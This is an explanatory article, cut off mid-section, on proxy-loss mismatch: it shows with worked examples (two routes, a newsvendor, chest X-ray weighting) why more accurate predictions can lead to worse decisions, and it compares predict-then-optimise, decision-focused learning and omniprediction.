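# Proxy-loss mismatch: why a model that predicts well can decide badly

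## How a better prediction can lead to a worse decision

Proxy-loss mismatch is the gap that can arise when people train a model to score well on one measure but judge the decisions they make with it by another. The measure that training minimises is the proxy loss. It is usually something convenient, such as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome or, for a language model, a penalty for giving low probability to the word that came next. The true objective is what the decisions are meant to achieve, such as a short journey, a low bill or a healthy patient.

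The problem is older than modern AI, and it belongs as much to statistics and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) as to machine learning. As the economists Dominitz and Manski recount in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), the statistician Abraham Wald was arguing in 1939 for a theory of statistics built around decisions. Most researchers instead treated prediction as a separate task, to finish before asking what the prediction is for.

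The usual way to combine prediction and decision is predict-then-optimise, which means fitting a predictor on a proxy loss, then taking the action that would be best if its predictions were true. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, give the example of vehicle routing. A model predicts the travel time on every road from the traffic, the weather and the time of day, and a solver (a program that finds the best allowed plan) picks routes as if those times were correct. Perfectly accurate travel times would give faster routes, but Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns that more accurate but still imperfect predictions do not in general lead to better decisions, either in theory or in practice.

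### Loss, model class and regret

A loss is a function that scores a single prediction. Write x for what the model gets to see, y for the outcome, and f(x) for the prediction. The squared-error loss is then

ℓ(f(x), y) = (y − f(x))²

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows quickly with the size of the miss. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of the loss over all the cases that might come up, weighted by how often they do:

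R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate this without knowing the distribution that generated the data, so training minimises the average loss over the n available examples instead.

A model class is the set of functions that a model can represent, whatever values its parameters take. For straight lines it is

F = {f : f(x) = ax + b, for some numbers a and b}

However much data one collects, training on this class returns a straight line. Let f_best be the best predictor of any kind, f_class the best one inside F, and f_n the one that training finds from n examples. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, split the trained model's shortfall into two parts:

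R(f_n) − R(f_best) = [R(f_n) − R(f_class)] + [R(f_class) − R(f_best)]

The left-hand bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having too few examples to find the best member of the class. The right-hand bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class itself, so more data does not reduce it. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes, enlarging the class lowers the approximation error but may raise the estimation error, because the best member of a larger class is harder to find with the same data.

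Misspecification is the case in which the class does not contain the truth:

f_best ∉ F

A textbook example of a misspecified model is a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Dominitz and Manski think misspecification is the norm. Medical researchers have long used simple parametric formulas for risk, and computer scientists now favour neural networks, which have structural assumptions of their own. They think only methods that assume little more than local smoothness can credibly be considered correctly specified in general, but those methods need so much data that many people avoid them.

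That covers prediction. For the decision, let c be a list of costs, w a plan, and S the feasible set, meaning all the plans that the rules allow. In routing, w has a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so the plan's total cost is the product c · w. The decision-maker does not know c and has only a prediction ĉ. The plug-in decision treats that prediction as the truth:

w(ĉ) = the plan w in S with the smallest ĉ · w

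Regret is the true cost of that plan minus the true cost of the best plan available:

regret = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the prediction leads to a plan as good as the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas turned the same quantity into a training loss, the SPO loss. If costs are still random once x is known, then c in this formula stands for their average given x. With linear costs, nothing else about the distribution affects which plan is best on average. Some authors, including Liu, instead compare with the plan one would have chosen knowing the costs that actually occurred. That adds an amount that no predictor can remove, and it leaves the ranking of predictors unchanged.

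### Two routes

A driver chooses between two routes every day. Route A always has a loss of 5. Route B is a shortcut with a loss of x squared, where x is the traffic level and is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The best policy is to take B when x is 0, 1 or 2 and A when x is 3 or 4, which gives an average loss of (0 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.

Suppose the driver's model of route B can only be a straight line. The average traffic level is 2, the average cost of B is 6, and least squares gives a slope of 4, so the best-fitting line is 4x − 2. It misses by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, for an average squared error of (4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2.8. The line 3x − 2 misses by 2, 0, 0, 2 and 6, for an average squared error of 44/5 = 8.8, about three times as large.

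| Traffic x | True cost of B | Best route | 4x − 2 gives | Driver takes | 3x − 2 gives | Driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B | −2 | B | −2 | B |
| 1 | 1 | B | 2 | B | 1 | B |
| 2 | 4 | B | 6 | **A** | 4 | B |
| 3 | 9 | A | 10 | A | 7 | A |
| 4 | 16 | A | 14 | A | 10 | A |

The driver with the better line makes the wrong choice at x = 2. The line predicts a cost of 6 for B, so the driver takes A at a cost of 5, when B would have cost 4. That is a regret of 1 on one day in five, or 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for the driver with the worse line, who always chooses correctly.

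Of the worse line's 44 units of squared error, 36 come from x = 4, where it predicts 10 for B and the true value is 16. That error does no harm, because the driver takes route A whenever the prediction for B is above 5. Squared error gives equal weight to misses of the same size at x = 4 and x = 2, even though they can cost the driver different amounts.

Every line with an average squared error below 3.8 makes the same mistake as the least-squares line, whose error is 2.8. Shifting the least-squares line up or down by d adds d² to its error, and rotating it about x = 2 to change its slope by t adds another 2t². Bringing the prediction at x = 2 below 5 requires lowering the line there by more than 1, so the error must exceed 2.8 + 1 = 3.8. Anyone who tries lines in order of fit will therefore go through all those with errors below 3.8 before reaching one that decides correctly.

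A prediction that fits poorly can also lead to bad decisions. For example, always predicting 6, the average cost of B, has a squared error of 34.8 and leads the driver to take route A every day, for a regret of 2.

Giving the model more capacity, meaning a richer model class, removes the conflict. If the model can be any quadratic, ax² + bx + k, least squares finds x² itself, with no error and no regret, so the driver no longer has to trade accuracy in one place for accuracy in another. The choice of loss also stops mattering, because minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error leads to x² too. Among straight lines, the choice does matter. Minimising the absolute error there gives 4x − 3, which puts B at exactly 5 when x = 2 and leaves the driver to choose at random. Dominitz and Manski make the general point about the logit model, a standard formula for probabilities. If the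 formula is wrong, least squares, least absolute deviations and maximum likelihood can give different parameters even with unlimited data.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give an early example with 20 data points and two roads whose costs curve with a single feature. Their least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver switches roads at the wrong point. The lines they fitted to the decision look nothing like the data, yet they lead to the right choice at every data point. To do this, the lines only need to cross somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. In Liu's version, the least-squares line puts the switch at x = 4, when it should be near x = 1. These examples are constructed, so they show that a better prediction can lead to a worse decision, but not how often this happens.

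Medicine has the same structure with real thresholds. Dominitz and Manski study a clinician who should treat a patient aggressively if the probability p of illness exceeds a threshold t, and otherwise watch and wait. In their simplest case, with welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected regret for one type of patient is

|p − t| × (the probability that the estimate of p falls on the wrong side of t)

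This formula does not include the distance between the estimate and the truth. For example, one American guideline recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. If a woman's true risk is 10% and her predicted risk is 30%, the prediction is off by 20 percentage points, but the advice is still right. For a woman whose true risk is 2%, a prediction of 1.5% is off by only half a percentage point, but it puts her below the threshold and makes the advice wrong.

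### Why small errors still help

There is a reassuring theorem about all this. For linear costs, regret is at most the prediction error times the size of the feasible set. Liu gives the proof, and it takes three lines. Add and subtract the predicted cost in the definition of regret:

regret = (c − ĉ) · (w(ĉ) − w(c)) + ĉ · (w(ĉ) − w(c))

The second term is zero or negative, because w(ĉ) is the cheapest plan under the predicted costs ĉ and so cannot cost more under them than w(c) does. Drop it, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths:

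regret ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ × ‖w(ĉ) − w(c)‖ ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ × diam(S)

The diameter of the feasible set, diam(S), is the greatest distance between any two allowed plans. So if the prediction error goes to zero, regret does too. The result also holds for other matched ways of measuring length, such as the sum of the absolute errors for the costs and the largest single difference for the plans.

Measured that way, the feasible set of the two-route problem has diameter 1, and regret on any given day is at most the absolute error in the predicted cost of B. The average absolute error for the line 4x − 2 is 1.6, so by the theorem its average regret is at most 1.6. The bound for 3x − 2 is 2. The actual average regrets are 0.2 and 0, so both bounds hold, but the bound is higher for 3x − 2 even though its regret is lower.

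A ceiling on regret limits how bad a model's decisions can be, but it doesn't determine the model's actual regret. Zero prediction error guarantees zero regret, but a model can have zero regret without zero error, and of two imperfect models, the one with the lower ceiling may have the higher regret. Liu explains the reason geometrically. The space of possible cost vectors divides into regions, one for each corner of the feasible set, and all the cost vectors in a region have the same best plan. A prediction can therefore be far from the truth without changing the decision, as long as it stays in the right region. For example, doubling every predicted cost can make the squared error enormous without changing which plan is cheapest.

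*On the rate of convergence of image classifiers* (2020) quotes a similar bound for classification, where the decision is which of two labels to assign. If a classifier estimates the probability of one label and assigns that label when the estimate is at least one half, its rate of extra mistakes is at most twice the average error in the estimated probability. The paper adds that this bound is not tight and that classification is therefore easier than estimating probabilities. If many wrong predictions lead to the right action, a model that predicts rather badly can still make good decisions.

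Predicting accurately and deciding well do not always conflict. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) points out that, with linear costs, minimising mean squared error can be consistent with reducing expected regret. Squared error counts every component of the prediction error, including those that do not affect the decision. A model with enough capacity can reduce all of them, but a more limited model has to leave some error, and the squared-error penalty does not depend on whether that error falls at a border between two plans.

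### Predicting the wrong quantity

People often confuse the two-route problem with a different one, in which the model is perfectly accurate about a quantity that the decision does not depend on. The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much stock to order before knowing demand, and unsold stock is worthless the next day.

Let each unit cost 2 to order, and let each unit of demand that the vendor cannot meet cost 10. Demand D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the vendor orders w units, the expected cost is

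2w + 10 × E[max(D − w, 0)] = 2w + (100 − w)²/20

Average demand is 50. A vendor who orders 50 pays 100 for stock and loses 125 in missed sales on average, for a total of 225. Ordering 80 costs 160 for stock and only 20 in lost sales, for a total of 180, the lowest any order can achieve. One more unit costs 2 and saves 10 only if demand exceeds the stock, so ordering more lowers the average total until the chance of running out falls to 2/10. That happens at 80, the 80% quantile of demand, which demand stays below four times in five. In general, with unit cost c and lost-sale cost p, the best order is the (p − c)/p quantile of demand.

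The vendor who orders 50 has forecast average demand exactly, with a model class that contains the truth and no shortage of data, but still pays 25% more than necessary. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls planning on the mean "fundamentally inconsistent" in this problem. The regret bound does not apply because it covers only costs that are linear in the unknown quantity, and the vendor's costs are not linear in demand. Running short by a unit costs the vendor a net 8, while over-ordering by a unit costs 2. A vendor who treats demand of 50 as certain expects to pay 100 but pays 225 on average.

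*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. Forecasting a quantile minimizes the expected value of a version of absolute error that penalizes misses more on one side than on the other. The paper then uses a simulation of a volatile asset to show what happens when the loss doesn't match the target. Three forecasters each issue 100,000 daily predictions. A statistician who knows the process that generates the data always forecasts the true mean, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest error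 relative to the forecast.

The statistician only needs to know which loss is in use. Forecasting the median instead of the mean lowers the absolute error to 0.86, the best result by a clear margin. The newsvendor's problem can be fixed in the same way. Training the model with an absolute error that penalizes under-forecasting four times as heavily as over-forecasting, to match the costs of 8 and 2, makes the proxy loss equal to the true objective up to a constant. But Liu reports counterexamples in versions of the problem with several products, where no single forecast of demand leads to the best order and the planner needs the whole distribution.

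### Four sources of mismatch

The newsvendor orders 50 because the proxy loss trains the model to predict mean demand, which is the wrong quantity for choosing an order. Neither a bigger model nor more data will fix this.

In the two-route example, the problem is the model's limited capacity. The target is correct, since the driver only needs to know the average cost of B, but the model class cannot represent that average at every traffic level. The proxy loss then determines at which traffic levels the errors occur, and these may be the levels where the better choice switches from one route to the other.

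Limited data adds estimation error, which usually makes decisions worse but can improve them. A driver who has seen route B only at traffic levels 0 and 1 will fit the line x, conclude that B always costs less than 5, and have a regret of 3. A driver who has seen only levels 1 and 2 will fit 3x − 2, which gives no regret, while one with complete data will fit 4x − 2 and make a mistake every fifth day. Dominitz and Manski found the same effect in their computations: with a poor combination of model and threshold, the worst-case regret was sometimes smaller in a small sample than in an infinite one. This happens because the infinite sample leads to the same wrong answer every time, while noise in a small sample occasionally puts the estimate on the right side of the threshold.

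Selection by an optimiser is the least intuitive of the four. Suppose that one road costs exactly 4.5, and the driver knows it. Another really costs 5, but the model predicts 4 or 6 with equal probability. Half the time the driver takes the second road and loses 0.5, so the average regret is 0.25. With ten such roads and independent errors, at least one is predicted to cost 4 on all but one day in 1,024. The solver picks it, and the average regret rises to almost 0.5. Each prediction is still off by 1, but the solver picks the lowest one, which is more likely to be an underestimate when there are more roads. This is one route to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

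Researchers who agree about all four sources still disagree about how to fix the problem. Some would predict well first and decide afterwards. Dominitz and Manski show an advantage of this approach. With a correct model and the right thresholds, regret goes to zero in the limit of unlimited data, whatever the decision-maker values, so the forecaster does not need to know those values. Advocates of decision-focused learning reply that correct models are rare, and they fit the predictor by the quality of the decisions it leads to. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, credits operations research with sharpening their view that learning should often aim at the quality of the final plan rather than at accuracy alone. Liu cautions that such training can help when the model class is misspecified but tends to learn more slowly when it is not.

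Another proposal comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often using a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes in response to actions. Under this proposal, the world model needs to be accurate only about the features that planning uses and can be wrong about the rest. The most sceptical position is that all of these proposals still train on some proxy for the goal, and that a strong enough optimiser will find cases where improving the proxy does not serve the goal.

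## The case for predicting well first and deciding afterwards

Many people predict first and decide afterwards because regression software is fast and familiar, and because the person who has to act on a forecast of travel times can understand it. A stronger reason is that this approach can lead to better decisions, even when they are judged only by regret.

### Learning faster from the same data

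With linear costs, the best decision depends only on the average costs given x, and training with squared error teaches a predictor to estimate those averages. Training on the decisions themselves also aims at the best plan, but it makes less use of the data. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows why with a very small example.

A decision-maker sees a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and chooses z = −1 or z = 1. The cost is z times y, where y is x plus random noise. The best choice is therefore −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The model has one unknown, θ, whose true value is 0:

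f(x) = x − θ

A decision-maker who trusts the model switches from 1 to −1 at x = θ instead of at 0, and so chooses wrongly whenever x lies between 0 and θ. The average regret over all x is θ²/2.

Least squares estimates θ as the average of x − y over all n data points, wherever they lie. Its expected regret is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Decision training chooses the switching point that would have given the lowest loss on the past data. Moving θ between two neighbouring values of x changes none of the past decisions, so every θ in that gap gives the same loss. Without noise, least squares would find θ exactly from a single observation, while decision training could only find the gap that contains it.

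Hu and colleagues simulated this 500 times at each of several sample sizes n between 32 and 2,048. Regret fell roughly as 1/n with least squares and as n^(−2/3) with decision training. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes ten times as much data with least squares and about 32 times as much with decision training.

Their general theorem depends on how often decisions are nearly tied. Let Δ(x) be the gap in average cost between the best plan and the next best one, leaving out exact ties. The condition is that for some α ≥ 0 and every δ > 0,

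P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ (constant × δ)^α

A larger α means near-ties are rarer. Every problem satisfies the condition with α = 0. With α = 1, the chance of a gap smaller than δ shrinks at least in proportion to δ. This happens in the example above and, more generally, when the average costs are linear in x and x has a bounded density. If the gap never falls below some positive minimum, α can be arbitrarily large.

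Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds regret by

predicting first: n^(−(1+α)/2)

training on decisions: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

With α = 0, both rates are 1/√n. With α = 1 they are 1/n and n^(−2/3), as in the simulation, and with α = 2 they are n^(−3/2) and n^(−3/4).

A rough calculation gives the first rate. With n data points, a prediction is typically off by about 1/√n. An error of that size changes the decision only if the gap is about as small, which happens with probability about (1/√n)^α, and the resulting regret is about 1/√n. Multiplying the two gives n^(−(1+α)/2). The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on regret leaves out the probability, so it gives only 1/√n.

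Hu and colleagues show that no method can improve in general on the slower rate for decision training if the only assumption is that the class of decision rules contains the best one. Least squares does better under the stronger assumption that the model class contains the true average costs. The theorem also requires that the class is not too complex and that a small average error implies a small error at almost every x.

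The assumption about the model class matters most. If the class does not contain the true model, then with more data least squares approaches the best-fitting member and decision training approaches the member with the lowest regret. These can differ, as they do in the two-route problem. Hu and colleagues tested this on a shortest-path problem with 40 road segments, whose average costs were fifth-degree polynomials in five features. Exact decision training was too slow, so they used SPO+, a substitute for regret that is easier to minimise. Least squares had lower regret when the model included the right polynomial terms, and SPO+ had lower regret when the model was linear. But even the best linear model could still have high regret. A flexible kernel model, which can approximate most smooth functions, did much better. With the kernel model, least squares again had lower regret than SPO+,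 and its regret fell towards zero almost as fast as with the correct polynomial. In this experiment, replacing a bad linear model reduced regret more than changing its loss did.

That option is not always available. A hospital, for example, may want a short decision tree that doctors can read, and Hu and colleagues concede that decision training has an advantage with such simple models.

The argument also requires linear costs, and the newsvendor's costs are not linear in demand. But if the decision-maker has a finite list of options, predicting the cost of each makes the problem linear again. A newsvendor could predict the average cost of ordering each quantity from 0 to 100 units, then choose the quantity with the lowest. That takes 101 predictions instead of one, and with several products the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hu and colleagues think that learning the decision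 rule directly may be more practical in such cases.

### One forecast, many decisions

If a road closes, a planner with good predictions of travel times can rerun the solver on the new map. A model trained on decisions may be accurate only where decisions on the old map required it. The objective can change as well. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. The same prediction might inform whether that person should go for a walk and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. A treatment invented later would bring risks that nobody could have included in the training loss.

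True probabilities would serve all these purposes. Suppose that the outcome y is 0 or 1, that p is the probability of 1, and that ℓ(y, t) is the loss from taking action t. The best action is

k(p) = the t with the smallest p × ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, t)

Finding the best action takes only the true probability p and the loss. But nobody knows the true probabilities, and a model fitted with one loss may lead to poor decisions under another. In one of Gopalan and colleagues' examples, the probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and the task is to separate likely cases from unlikely ones with a straight line. The best direction for the line depends on the relative weight given to false alarms and missed cases. Rescaling the output of a model fitted for one weighting does not give the best line for another.

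An omnipredictor is a single predictor f that comes with a guarantee for a whole family of losses. The guarantee is relative to a comparison class C of decision rules, such as all linear rules or all decision trees of a certain depth. For every loss ℓ in the family,

average loss of k(f(x)) ≤ average loss of the best rule in C for ℓ + δ

where δ is a small allowance. The best rule in C can be different for each loss, while f stays the same. One forecast therefore does about as well as a whole set of specialised rules, each chosen with full knowledge of its loss.

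A strong form of calibration makes this possible. Ordinary calibration means that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For predicted costs, it means that the average cost on days with a given prediction equals that prediction. In the two-route problem, the least-squares line 4x − 2 is not calibrated, because it predicts 6 at a traffic level where route B always costs 4. Replacing each of its predictions with the average cost on the days when it made that prediction gives x² and removes the regret, without any refitting. Ordinary calibration is not enough in general, though. Always predicting 6, the average cost of B, is perfectly calibrated, but the driver still takes route A every day.

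Multicalibration, which researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced in 2018, rules out the constant prediction. It requires that among cases with the same prediction, no function in C has much correlation left with the outcome. In the version that Gopalan and colleagues use,

|Cov(c(x), y)| among cases with the same prediction ≤ α, on average, for every c in C

The constant prediction of 6 fails this test if C includes traffic itself. All days share the same prediction, and traffic and cost have a covariance of 8 across them.

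The proof that multicalibration gives an omnipredictor takes three steps. It assumes that the loss is convex in the action and that a one-unit change in the action changes the loss by at most B. It then considers all the cases with the same prediction p, and any competing rule c from the class.

1. The rule c may choose many different actions in these cases. Replace them with two: its average action in the cases where y turns out to be 1, and its average action where y turns out to be 0. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss.
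2. Multicalibration makes those two averages nearly equal, since c has almost no correlation with y in these cases. Replacing both with a single action therefore adds little to the loss.
3. The best single action for cases in which y = 1 with probability p is k(p), and this is what the user of the forecast already does.

The forecast therefore does worse than c by at most 2αB. The same argument covers weighted sums of rules in C, but the bound grows with the weights.

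An algorithm can build such a predictor by finding a rule in C that still correlates with the outcome among cases with the same prediction, using it to split those cases, and repeating until no such rule is left. This requires only a learning method that does slightly better than chance whenever some rule in C does well. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) credits Globus-Harris and colleagues with a simpler version that runs ordinary squared-error regression over C. The finished predictor can be more complex than any rule in C, so omniprediction does not show that a simple model can serve every purpose.

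The guarantee also covers only comparisons with functions in the chosen class. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where y is 1 when their sum is even. No linear function of the features correlates with y, so predicting ½ every time is perfectly multicalibrated for linear functions. For convex losses it is an omnipredictor, because no linear function does better. But the rule "say 1 if at least two features are 1" is right three times in four, and someone who knew the pattern would always be right. That rule is a threshold of a linear function, which is not itself linear, so the guarantee does not cover it.

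Removing the limit on the comparison class makes the task about as hard as learning the true probabilities. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) considers every loss between 0 and 1 that the true probability minimises. If D is the average distance between a forecast and the true probability, the forecast's worst shortfall over all these losses is between D²/210 and 2D. With ten features and no assumption beyond moderate smoothness, D can fall as slowly as n^(−1/12), where n is the sample size, so halving D can take 4,096 times as much data. With a limited class, the shortfall can instead fall as √(V/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the class. That rate is also the best possible for a single loss such as the error rate, so predicting well enough for every user's loss takes roughly as much data as doing so for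 one.

Multicalibration is more than the task requires. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that methods that use it as a step learn more slowly than the best ones, and *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not be right on average. In the example with three features, if the prediction stays at ½ when y is 0 but rises to 1 when y is 1, every prediction is at least as close to the truth as before, so decisions are no worse. Yet the average prediction is now ¾ for an event that happens half the time.

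Such a forecast is good enough for choosing actions, but not for estimating how much better those actions will do than a competing rule. Casacuberta and colleagues show that making this estimate from the forecasts alone is a stronger guarantee, which does require both a form of calibration and forecasts that are unbiased across the comparison class.

Other recent work widens the range of uses. *Panprediction* (2025) covers many prediction tasks as well as many losses, and *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) allows more than two outcomes. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) does so for data that arrive one case at a time, with a shortfall of at most twice the multicalibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows how to learn a single correction for an existing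 predictor. This correction does about as well as any other in a given family, for all decision tasks at once.

### The 99-to-1 experiments

When a hospital knows in advance that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers commonly multiply the training loss on pneumonia images by 99 instead of training a general-purpose forecast. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps.

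They compared two procedures. The first, weighted training, minimises a weighted log loss, −w × log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class and w is the weight on that class. The second trains on unweighted log loss and then adjusts the predicted probabilities with a formula. They judged both by the weighted loss on test images, which is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise.

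The X-ray experiments used 91,324 chest images, each with a single label, and a 121-layer network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Autor and colleagues gave extra weight to one of four conditions at a time, ranging in frequency from pneumonia (0.3% of the training images) to infiltration (10.5%). A fifth version weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. They also fine-tuned a transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, with extra weight on the hardest class in each. They ran every version five times. They scaled the weights to keep the comparison fair, so that a model predicting only the overall class frequencies would have the same loss under both procedures.

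| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
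| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting an unweighted model's predictions after training gave a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in all seven versions. In every version except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, it did better at every stage of training. Without the adjustment, the unweighted model did worse than weighted training. Both procedures were scored at each run's best point on the test images, which a hospital could not identify in advance.

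Utility in the table is the weighted share of images the model classifies correctly, so it is closer to measuring the quality of a decision. The differences in utility are smaller. The pneumonia score improved by almost 6%, but the averages for cardiomegaly and infiltration did not change.

To explain the results, Autor and colleagues borrow from the economics of incentives and treat training as two tasks. The model must learn which X-rays are more likely to show pneumonia, and it must choose what to output given what it has learned. They argue that the weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

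The case with two classes shows the difference. Let q be the true frequency of pneumonia in a group of X-rays that the model cannot tell apart. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the model's expected loss from predicting p for the group is

−0.99 × q × log p − 0.01 × (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The p that minimises it is

p = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01(1 − q))

The best output is 50% if q is 1%, 92% if q is 10%, and 99% if q is 50%. These outputs are right for choosing when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because a doctor should then treat the patient if the risk is above 1%, which is where the output crosses 50%. In the experiments, the same formula was used to adjust an unweighted model's probabilities.

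The weights also affect learning. Suppose the model starts with a group of X-rays at 50% and learns to split it into two equal groups, one at 10% and one at 90%. The model has learned a lot. With equal weights of ½, the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.347 to 0.163. With the 99-to-1 weights, it falls from 0.0280 to 0.0194, a drop about one twenty-first as large. The output was already 99% for the whole group, and it moves only to 92% for one half and 99.9% for the other.

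Multiplying the weighted loss by a constant does not solve this. Autor and colleagues point out that engineers would offset a larger loss with a smaller learning rate, and that the shape of the loss would stay the same. In the example, the split removes 53% of the unweighted loss but only 31% of the weighted loss.

Their measure of the incentive to learn is the slope of the lowest achievable loss as q changes:

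slope = −w₁ × log p + w₂ × log(1 − p)

where w₁ is the weight on pneumonia and w₂ the weight on its absence. At q = 10%, the slope is 1.10 with equal weights and 0.06 with 99-to-1 weights. The difference is smaller for rare conditions. At pneumonia's frequency of 0.3%, the weighted slope is still half the unweighted one, and below about 1 in 10,000 it is the steeper of the two. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might therefore work better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Earlier work by three of them on pneumonia as a two-class problem found effects in the same direction but small, and they suspect that the harm grows with the number of classes.

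The experiments do not measure these incentives directly, and noise could also explain the results. Only about 200 training images show pneumonia, and with 99-to-1 weights they carry around 23% of the total weight, so the peculiarities of those few images strongly influence the model. Autor and colleagues consider a classical version of this explanation, in which unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that the unweighted model should then have performed better without any adjustment. But a more precise estimate of q would still need converting to the 99-to-1 scale, so their objection does not rule out noise. If noise is the cause, the gap should shrink as the number of pneumonia images grows, but the practical advice is the same under either explanation.

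### What adjusting afterwards cannot fix

The X-ray experiments are weaker evidence against decision-focused learning than they may appear, because a weighted log loss does not measure the regret of a decision. If the model raises its estimate for a sick patient from 10% to 50%, the weighted loss for that patient falls by about 70%. But the doctor treats anyone whose estimated risk is above 1%, so the patient is treated either way and the regret does not change. Autor and colleagues compared two ways of training a predictor on log loss, neither of which used regret. Their results count against the common belief that putting the right costs into the training loss must help.

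Regret can be hard to train on because it changes only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a training method that follows the slope gets no direction from it. Methods such as SPO+ therefore replace regret with a smoother loss.

A more basic limit is that any adjustment can use only what the model has learned. The formula above turns one probability into another, so two X-rays with the same predicted probability before the adjustment also have the same one after it, even if only one of the patients needs treatment.

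A small change to the two-route problem shows how this can happen. Suppose route A costs 2 instead of 5, while route B still costs 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 at traffic levels 0 to 4. The driver should then take B only at levels 0 and 1. Suppose also that the model can only divide the levels into a low group and a high group, with one predicted cost of B for each. Least squares puts the first three levels together and predicts 1.67 for them and 12.5 for the other two, with an average squared error of 6.6. Because 1.67 is less than 2, the driver takes B at level 2, at a cost of 4 instead of 2.

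Changing the driver's threshold or rescaling the predictions cannot correct this mistake, because the model gives the same prediction at level 2 as at levels 0 and 1. Recalibration does not help either, since both predictions already equal the average cost in their group. The driver needs a different grouping, with levels 0 and 1 in the low group and the other three in the high group. The average squared error of that grouping is 14.6, more than twice that of the current one, so least squares does not produce it. Training on regret would produce it, because no other grouping leads to the right route every day.

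## The case for training on the cost of the decision

Advocates of decision-focused learning assume that a model will be wrong somewhere, whatever its parameters. The choice of loss determines where the errors fall, and advocates want them to fall where the action stays the same. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, contrast a model trained on squared error, which tends to go wrong in rare cases, with one trained on decisions, which goes wrong where the wrong plan is only slightly worse than the best one.

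The same idea also supports keeping simple models. A class of simple models may contain no accurate predictor but still contain one that always leads to the right plan. The straight lines in the two-route problem are an example of such a class.

The SPO loss applies this view by using the regret, c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c), as the training target. This changes only how the model is trained, since the model still predicts costs and the solver still plans with them.

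Under this definition, a model that predicts zero for every cost could have zero loss without having learned anything, because all plans would tie and the solver might happen to pick the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the solver picks the worst of the tied plans.

### Cones of costs

For linear costs, the geometry shows which errors matter. A corner w₁ of the feasible set is the best plan for every cost vector c that satisfies

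c · w₁ ≤ c · w₂ for every other corner w₂

If c satisfies these inequalities, so does any positive multiple of c, and so does the sum of any two vectors that satisfy them. The cost vectors that share a best plan therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone has flat faces, and on each face two plans tie for best.

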